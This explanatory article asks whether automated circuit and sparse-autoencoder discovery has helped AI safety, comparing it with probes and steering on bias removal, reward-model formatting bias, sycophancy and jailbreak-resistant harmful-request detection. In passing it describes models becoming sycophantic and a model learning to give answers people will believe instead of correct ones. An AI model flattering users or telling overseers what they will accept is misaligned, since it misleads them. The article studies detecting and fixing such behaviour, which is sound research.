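# Has automated circuit and subspace discovery helped AI safety so far?

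## What automated discovery produces and what counts as a safety payoff

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior through the computations inside it. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training adjusts its billions of numerical weights, and developers don't know the steps the model uses to answer questions or write code. In automated discovery, an algorithm searches a model's internals for the parts, directions and pathways that cause a behavior, without a person naming them first. Researchers have built such algorithms since about 2023.

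Safety is one of the main reasons for this work. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) listed the field's goals, including monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing its internal mechanisms and predicting how it will act in unfamiliar situations. They wrote that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before reaching them. Whether automated discovery has brought any of these goals closer depends on what the methods return and what a developer could have achieved with less effort.

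### Activations, components and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for trials, has twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The heads and MLPs are the model's components. Each component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it, so any component can influence any later one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and roughly 32,000 connections (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*).

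Few of those connections matter for any one behavior, such as predicting "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A circuit is a small subset of components and connections that can produce such a behavior by itself.

To test whether a component belongs to the circuit, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a corrupted version of the prompt, in which a different name changes the right answer, and store the activations. Then they run the original prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value. If the model now gives "John" a lower probability, the component mattered. Patching is a mild form of ablation, which means switching off an internal part to see what changes. It replaces the part's activation with one the model computes on other text, rather than with zero.

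Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and the work starts again with every new behavior. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that earlier teams followed. Researchers choose a behavior, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a score for how strongly the model shows it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLP layers. They then run patching experiments one after another until they can remove nothing more from the circuit. Conmy and colleagues automated only this last step. People still choose the behavior beforehand and work out afterwards what each remaining component does.

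### ACDC

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), runs the patching experiments in a fixed order. It measures damage with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the full model gives each possible next token t the probability P(t) and the pruned model gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

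1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output. Take one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with the stored one.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ since the last accepted cut, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the other connections into that component, then move back toward the input.

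Suppose the full model gives "John" 90% and "Mary" 10%, and τ is 0.05. Cutting one connection shifts the split to 80/20, a divergence of 0.037, which is below τ, so the algorithm keeps the cut. Cutting a second connection shifts the split to 70/30 and raises the divergence to 0.116. That rise of about 0.08 exceeds τ, so the algorithm restores the second connection. Because each comparison starts from the already pruned model, many small losses can add up.

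Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Earlier manual work had identified all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. The algorithm also failed in ways that matter for safety. It tended to miss "negative" heads, which push against the right answer, because it looks for components that support a score and overlooks those that lower it. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold, the score and the choice of corrupted prompts.

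The need for well-matched prompt pairs also limits circuit discovery. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the practical bottleneck that has kept the method largely to a few standard tasks. It is easy to make a pair by swapping a name, but there is no obvious one-word change that would remove deception from a long conversation.

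### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every connection it tests. That is feasible for 32,000 connections but infeasible for large models divided into small parts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of an output score with respect to an internal value is the rate at which the score changes when that value moves slightly. If the rate stayed constant, the effect of a patch would be

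estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × gradient.

For a component with many activations, the formula multiplies the change in each activation by its gradient and adds the products. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to connections, ranked them by the size of the estimate, and kept the top ones. Two forward passes supply the original and replacement values, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

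The rate does not stay constant, though. In a toy case, suppose a head copies a name to the output. The share of its attention on that name is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is an internal value, and the output score is ten times that share. The replacement value for a is 0.

| Original value of a | Gradient there | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.35 | −0.5 × 2.35 = −1.18 | −1.22 |
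| 5 | 0.066 | −5 × 0.066 = −0.33 | −4.93 |

The estimate is nearly right at 0.5 but too small by a factor of about fifteen at 5. At 5, the head already gives the name 99% of its attention, so a small change has almost no effect and the gradient is tiny, even though removing the information would halve the score.

Kramár and colleagues found this saturation in real models, along with errors from cancellation. For example, a component may raise the score by 5.0 directly and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11%, the estimate falls to almost zero. They advise using attribution patching as a filter and then checking the top candidates with real patching. This check removes false positives but doesn't recover components that the filter ranked too low, which is the worse error for an auditor looking for a dangerous mechanism.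 To bound what the filter could have missed, they also patch random groups of the remaining components.

The choice of score can also make the method fail. The KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and so is every estimate. Syed and colleagues used other scores, such as the difference between the model's raw outputs (logits) for the right and wrong answers. Their estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although they matched real patching only loosely on the one small model where this was checked (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit).

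The size of the errors varies widely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. One head of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, was the seventh most important on the John-and-Mary task, but the estimates ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for how fast the gradient changes. It takes two to three times as much compute and raised that head to 12th place. In the toy case above, the extra term moves the estimate from −0.33 to −1.15, still far from the true effect of −4.93. For such large swaps, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several small steps and correct each one.

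### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit of heads and neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which remains in dispute. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons, and that this works because only a few concepts are present at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to recover those directions from the model's activations, without labels or a behavior chosen in advance.

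In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, with simplified letters, an SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a loss to minimize:

- encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + b
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the model's activation at one token. The matrix E turns it into a much longer list z, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, using one column of D for each active latent. The first term of the loss penalizes error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, so it doesn't need the second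 term.

Researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, but its reconstructions of those activations were far from perfect. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

The latents come without labels, so Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each one from samples of text on which that latent was active. The model then used the description to predict where else the latent would be active, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one SAE, "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the second description failed to predict its latent's activity. Researchers can also trace how one latent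 influences another, and a diagram of these influences for a single prompt is called an attribution graph.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an activation subspace, a set of directions that together carry one piece of information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begin with a candidate algorithm that a person has written down, such as "check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, compare". DAS then tests whether the network holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results somewhere, in four steps:

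1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
3. Copy a few coordinates from the source run into the base run.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish.

If those coordinates carry the intermediate result, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make this happen as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

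Their two-neuron example shows why the rotation matters. The network outputs "true" only when both inputs are 1. It rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, adds the two results and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means "true". Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the first input from source to base should change the output from "false" to "true". Copying the first neuron's value instead gives −0.26, which is still "false", because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs as separate coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from source to base and rotating forward again gives +0.08, which is "true".

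DAS is a borderline case of automated discovery. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method because a person specifies what to look for and the algorithm finds where it is. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used a later version that also learns how many directions the subspace needs. It studied how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, judges whether a price lies between two bounds. Of the four candidate algorithms the researchers proposed, the two that check the price against one or both bounds fit well, and the other two did not. The method could not have revealed an algorithm that nobody had proposed. A good fit also needs to be compared with a control. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, it found nothing in small ones, but in very large ones the swaps began to produce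 the predicted outputs more often.

### The simpler rivals

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In one, researchers take a network apart and then try to work out what the pieces do. In the other, the top-down approach, they start with a concept they already have in mind and look for it inside the model. Top-down tools are older and need far fewer resources.

A linear probe is a simple classifier on a model's activations. A researcher collects labeled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activation x for each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·x + b) gives the probability of "harmful", where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Applying the fitted probe to a new activation takes only one weighted sum. However, the probe picks up whatever correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses that information.

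To make a steering vector, researchers average a model's activations on prompts that show a trait and subtract the average on contrasting prompts without it. They change the model's behavior by adding or subtracting a multiple of this vector while the model runs.

Other competing methods don't inspect or directly edit the model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. For example, a developer can tell the model in its prompt to ignore an applicant's gender, question it about its own behavior, or have a second model read its answers. A developer who has the training data can search it for examples that might have caused an unwanted behavior, or remove those examples and retrain the model.

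### What counts as a payoff

A method can reveal real structure in a model and still make no difference to safety. The test for every case below is therefore whether the method achieved something on a safety task that a baseline did not. The baseline is a method that has the same information but uses fewer resources.

A fair comparison depends largely on giving both methods the same information. If an SAE-based detector learns from a thousand labeled requests, the probe it is compared with should be trained on the same thousand. If a team uses an SAE because it has no labels, prompting or a search through the data is a fairer baseline than a probe that needs them. Access also matters, because an outside auditor without the model's weights cannot use any white-box method.

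The question is whether automated discovery has helped in practice so far, and a tool that only matches a probe while using many times the resources has not yet done so. This standard is strict for a young technology, which may do worse than simpler methods now but overtake them later. It also ignores scientific value, which many researchers consider reason enough to do the work.

Safety payoffs come in three kinds, each with its own measure of success. A tool helps detect a known problem, such as a harmful request, if it catches more cases at the same rate of false alarms, especially on inputs unlike the training examples. It helps fix a problem if it removes the unwanted behavior with less damage to the model's other behavior. It helps discover an unknown problem if investigators who use it find a flaw that equally skilled investigators without it miss. Researchers often measure this on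 test models with a planted behavior, where they know the right answer.

The theoretical case for automated discovery is strongest for the last of these, because nobody can train a probe for a problem nobody has named. *Position* (2025) argues this in its subtitle, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns". The argument applies better to SAEs than to the other methods here. ACDC and attribution patching start from a behavior that someone has already noticed, and DAS starts from a guess about how the model works. These methods can explain a known problem or locate it for repair, but they will not detect one that nobody has noticed.

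Any gain has to be weighed against the compute used to train the tool, the compute used to produce each result, and the hours people spend. SAEs take the most compute to train, although a single one can be modest. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one data-center GPU. Covering a whole model takes far more. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, training took over 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Many later users can reuse trained SAEs, but each new question still takes hours of reading latents or writing prompt pairs.

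| Method | What people supply | Cost before first use | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | A behavior, prompt pairs, a threshold; a reading of the circuit | None | One model run per connection |
| Attribution patching | A behavior, prompt pairs, an output score; a check of the top results | None | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
| SAE | Names for the latents, and a check of those names | Training on up to billions of tokens | One model run plus the encoder |
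| DAS | A candidate algorithm and input pairs | Training a rotation for each candidate | Two model runs per swap |
| Linear probe | Labeled examples | One model run per example and a quick fit | One model run plus a weighted sum |
| Steering vector | Contrasting prompts | One model run per prompt | One addition per token |
| Prompting | An instruction or a question | None | One model run |
| Data search or editing | An idea of what to look for | None | A pass through the data; new training after an edit |

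## Removing a gender cue from a job classifier

Classifiers often learn shortcuts. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can label every training example correctly by detecting gender, but it will then misclassify male nurses. The usual remedy is to add labeled examples that break the pattern. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed removing the shortcut without such examples, by finding the SAE latents behind it and switching them off. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), was the first well-known use of automated discovery to debug a model.

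### How SHIFT works

SHIFT starts from a classifier that reads a language model's activations, and from SAEs already trained on that model.

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the ones with large effects.
2. Have a person judge each of these latents. The person reads the texts on which the latent is most active, looks at which tokens become more or less likely when it is off, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
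3. Ablate the latents judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

Only the first step is automated. It uses a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points between the original value and the replacement. In the toy case of the saturated attention head, this average gives −5.54, which is closer to the true effect of −4.93 than the plain estimate of −0.33. A biography has no matching corrupted version, so the replacement value for each latent is zero.

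### Nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. The training data included only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

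On the test set, the biased classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time (a later critique gives 63%), and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The first step of SHIFT returned 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining did not bring the shortcut back, because the ablation had removed most of the gender information available to the classifier.

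The SAEs mattered to this result. When the researchers tried the same procedure with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced data, which SHIFT did not use, to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender cue, but reached only 75.5% accuracy. Concept bottleneck probing, a rival method that classifies each text by how closely it matches a list of named concepts, reached 83.3%.

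### Deleting the words instead

A critique published in 2025 repeated the experiment and found much simpler ways to get the same result. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belonged to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers before any attention head or MLP has run, so those numbers depend only on the word and not on its context. Ablating those ten alone gave 85.6%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same figure, 86%, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

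The critique also includes a baseline that doesn't use SAEs. This baseline deletes pronouns and titles such as "she", "his" and "Mrs." from the biographies and trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining text.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
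| SHIFT, only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst-off group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often.

The word-deletion figure comes from a classifier on layer 1 of the model. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion gave 86.5%, a little below SHIFT. A developer with only the biased data would have no test scores to choose between the two layers. But the task hardly needs a language model. With a different model, a classifier that read only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

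This makes Bias in Bios a weak test. The gender cue is contained in a handful of words, so an SAE whose latents recognized only individual words would pass. The cues that matter for safety, such as a model flattering its user, aren't confined to a few words. The experiment did show that ablating latents can remove a cue thoroughly enough that retraining does not restore it, which was uncertain beforehand. It can't show that SHIFT would succeed where word deletion fails. If SHIFT worked here because it amounted to deleting words, the two methods may well fail in the same cases.

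Removing the 45 latents outside the embedding layer, but not the other ten, raised accuracy from 61.9% to 84%, which is the best evidence against that worry. But accuracy for the worst-off group was only 58.5%, and a latent in a later layer can still track a single word.

Word deletion requires someone to know that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT's second step can reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. The difference is small on this dataset, because a list of the words that best separate the two classes would have "he" and "she" near the top.

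### Overseeing a model without data that isolates the cue

Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, answered the critique in a discussion under a March 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers. He agreed that the task had turned out easier than expected, and said he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. But he was impressed that SHIFT could remove a known cue without labeled data that isolates it. He had never considered discovering the gender cue the impressive part, and wasn't sure interpretability helps with that. He expected most of interpretability's value to come from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition", and about 35% from finding problems nobody had anticipated.

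His example from safety is a model trained on people's judgments of its answers. The model might learn to give the answer it computes to be correct, or the answer people will believe is correct. These differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases the labelers mark the wrong answer as right. More labels from the same people would therefore not separate the two mechanisms, but someone who could read the latents behind the answers might be able to tell them apart.

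As Marks said, an easy task doesn't refute this argument, but it gives the argument little support. Word deletion also works without gender labels, so even under the conditions Marks set, it took less work than SHIFT on this task. His argument now depends on cues that a word list can't capture, and Bias in Bios doesn't contain any.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice, arguing that interpretability takes a lot of work and that a team that put the same effort into creating data could usually produce examples that isolate the cue. This is plainly right for gender, since a script that swaps "she" for "he" can turn a female nurse's biography into a male nurse's without changing the profession label. The objection is weaker for Marks's example of the mistaken judges. Researchers can write questions about common misconceptions, where they know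 the right answer and can predict the popular one. They can't do this for questions whose answers nobody knows, and a repair learned from the misconception questions may not work on these.

SHIFT also needs data beyond the biased biographies. Marks and colleagues interpreted the latents using the Pile, a collection of general text that includes many women who are not nurses. This text had no gender labels, but it made it easy to see that a latent responds to women in general. For a subtler concept, someone with only the biased data might struggle to tell the cue from what it correlates with.

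### Harder classification tasks

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT's second step by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score how closely each latent relates to gender and to profession. Claude's scores agreed moderately with human scores (Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They needed only one TopK SAE, at layer 4, to reach 90% on the original task. They also added a task using Amazon reviews, where the classifier has to separate the product category from whether the review is positive.

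On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the classifier barely relied on the gender cue. Trained on male professors and female nurses, it already scored 86% on profession in the balanced test because it relied mainly on profession. The researchers therefore reversed the test, ablating latents for profession, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%. This measures how well an SAE separates two concepts, but nobody would want to make this change to a real job classifier.

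The test then became part of a standard benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight pairs of classes and more than 200 SAEs. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy).

For the original SHIFT result before retraining, this score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The benchmark uses a classifier trained on labels for the unwanted cue to choose which latents to ablate. This makes it quick to run, and *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it to compare SAE designs. But a developer with those labels could also build a balanced training set, so a high score is not evidence for Marks's argument.

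For most SAE designs, the benchmark score fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, which bears on whether SHIFT could scale. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept over many narrow latents, so ablating twenty of them leaves part of the cue behind. A person doing SHIFT by hand would then have to find all of those latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, generally improved with size.

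Two studies from November 2026 come closer to working without labels. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tried to erase an unwanted attribute from numerical summaries of legal documents. Erasing SAE directions did not consistently beat principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Choosing the SAE directions with an automatic score barely beat choosing them at random. In one dataset, a linear classifier could still detect the attribute with a score of 0.616 after the automatic choice and 0.630 after the random one, where 0.5 is chance. But no person or language model read the latents, so the study did not test the step that SHIFT relies on.

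*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did include that step, in a medical task. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an SAE on an image model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of 120 latents marked something other than evidence of the disease. It picked out latents for drains, as well as for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used those latents to find directions in the activations, then trained the classifier with a penalty for depending on those directions.

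Ordinary training scored 33.3% on the worst-off group and balanced training scored 56.0%. Several versions of the SAE-guided method matched or exceeded the balanced result, although nobody had told the language model to look for drains. This result is better than the one on biographies, because no simple edit removes a drain from an X-ray. The method still relied on labels, since the directions came from 600 images that the researchers had balanced by disease and drain, and they used drain labels to tune the settings. Some of the gain over a single direction computed from drain labels came from using up to eight directions, which helped with labeled images too. With 25 test patients per group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

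### Reward models and sycophancy

The 2025 critique called for tests on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns. Many reward models give higher scores to neatly formatted answers than to correct ones. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used published SAEs to reduce this bias in six reward models. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists), found the ten latents that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, and switched them off during scoring.

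Average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on pairs where the wrong answer was formatted and the correct one was plain. It fell by 5.1 points when the formatting favored the correct answer, as expected if the models had been relying on formatting. Average accuracy over all pairs barely changed.

Subtracting a steering vector computed from the same pairs, the simpler method in this comparison, lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. This is too little evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires an SAE. The baseline subtracts the full vector from both formatted and plain answers. On one model, this reversed the bias, raising accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% where formatting favored the wrong answer and lowering it from 88.9% to 20.8% where formatting favored the right one. The main comparison doesn't include a smaller correction,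 which might have done better. It also doesn't include stripping the Markdown from both answers before scoring them, which is equivalent to the word-deletion baseline. Because the method starts with pairs that isolate the cue, it supports the view that such data is easy to create.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is closer to the cues Marks had in mind. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used SAE latents to locate neurons involved in sycophancy, then corrected those neurons through further training. This method also starts from labeled examples, in this case sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. It used an SAE, even though that made the classifier less accurate, because the SAE identified specific neurons to change.

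Fel and colleagues studied a case where the training data did not isolate the cue. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic when its developers train it on pairs of replies to prefer one over the other. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly. The likely cause is that the preferred replies came from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, a difference that can't be seen in any single pair.

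The remedy that worked was top-down. The researchers computed a direction by contrasting sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, then penalized the model for relying on it during training. The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from preference training, while its sycophancy stayed close to the level before that training. The same approach worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The approach didn't need an SAE because the researchers could name sycophancy in advance and get examples of it from outside the training data.

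## Detecting harmful requests with sparse autoencoders and with linear probes

A company that offers a language model to the public has to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harms. Companies train their models to refuse these requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to comply anyway), so companies also run a separate detector on what users type. Labeled examples of harmful requests are easy to collect, so the natural baseline is a linear probe.

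### Google DeepMind's test on unseen jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes in March 2025, in the post under which Marks discussed SHIFT. Their team had put much of its effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already compete with simpler tools on some practical task.

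The task was to decide whether a user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model complied. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, for instance because they asked only how many words the text contained. The main test used other datasets, two jailbreaks that were absent from training, and two new kinds of harmless request about harmful-looking text: repeating it in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words. The training set had 4,046 examples, and this test had 3,850.

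The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it puts a weight on every number in the activation, so it can fit many incidental patterns in the training data. A sparse SAE probe puts weights on only a few latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and each concept has its own latent, a sparse probe should depend on those concepts and not on the wording of any particular jailbreak.

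The dense probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The best single latent could not fully separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they did nearly as well on fresh examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The SAEs were trained on general text, so they might have lacked concepts specific to chat, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

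The gap arises partly because the SAE discards information that the task needs. The researchers showed this by training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so that the probe was not restricted to a few latents. On the new jailbreaks, it scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE. A score of about 0.95 means ranking about one pair in twenty the wrong way round, compared with at most one in a thousand for the original probe.

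SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find mistakes in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The corrections also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, and they acknowledged that this put SAEs at a disadvantage in the comparison.

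### Scarce, noisy and unfamiliar data

Detecting harmful intent might be a task that SAEs are poorly suited to. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

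Their comparison imitates a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the best one on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and repeated the selection. SAEs help if the second choice scores higher on the test data. Choosing on validation data guards against trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

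They expected SAE probes to help little when data were plentiful, so they also tested conditions in which a dense probe should struggle. When wrong labels or unfamiliar test data made the validation data unreliable, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
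| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Unfamiliar test data | Language, spelling or type of example, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

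A latent with a convincing label can still mislead researchers. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. A detector for harmful requests built on such a latent would miss the same request in another language.

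Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this gave the SAE probes information from the whole prompt, while the probes they were compared with used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added an attention probe, which also uses the whole prompt and learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

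The researchers got the same result when they looked for errors in datasets. In a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation separated the two classes with a score of 0.82. The AI texts usually ended in a period and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was also most active on punctuation.

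SAEs kept some advantage in finding wrong labels in a dataset of sentences marked grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labeled as correct. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also helped find the wrong labels, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that existing SAE tools made such problems much easier to find, though nobody has yet measured the time saved. The two researchers also suspected that their baseline would miss a shortcut that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data, since a probe gives one direction while an SAE gives many.

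### Linear probes in deployed systems

Google has since put probes into Gemini, its main public model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were built. A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. The best probes judged prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either method alone.

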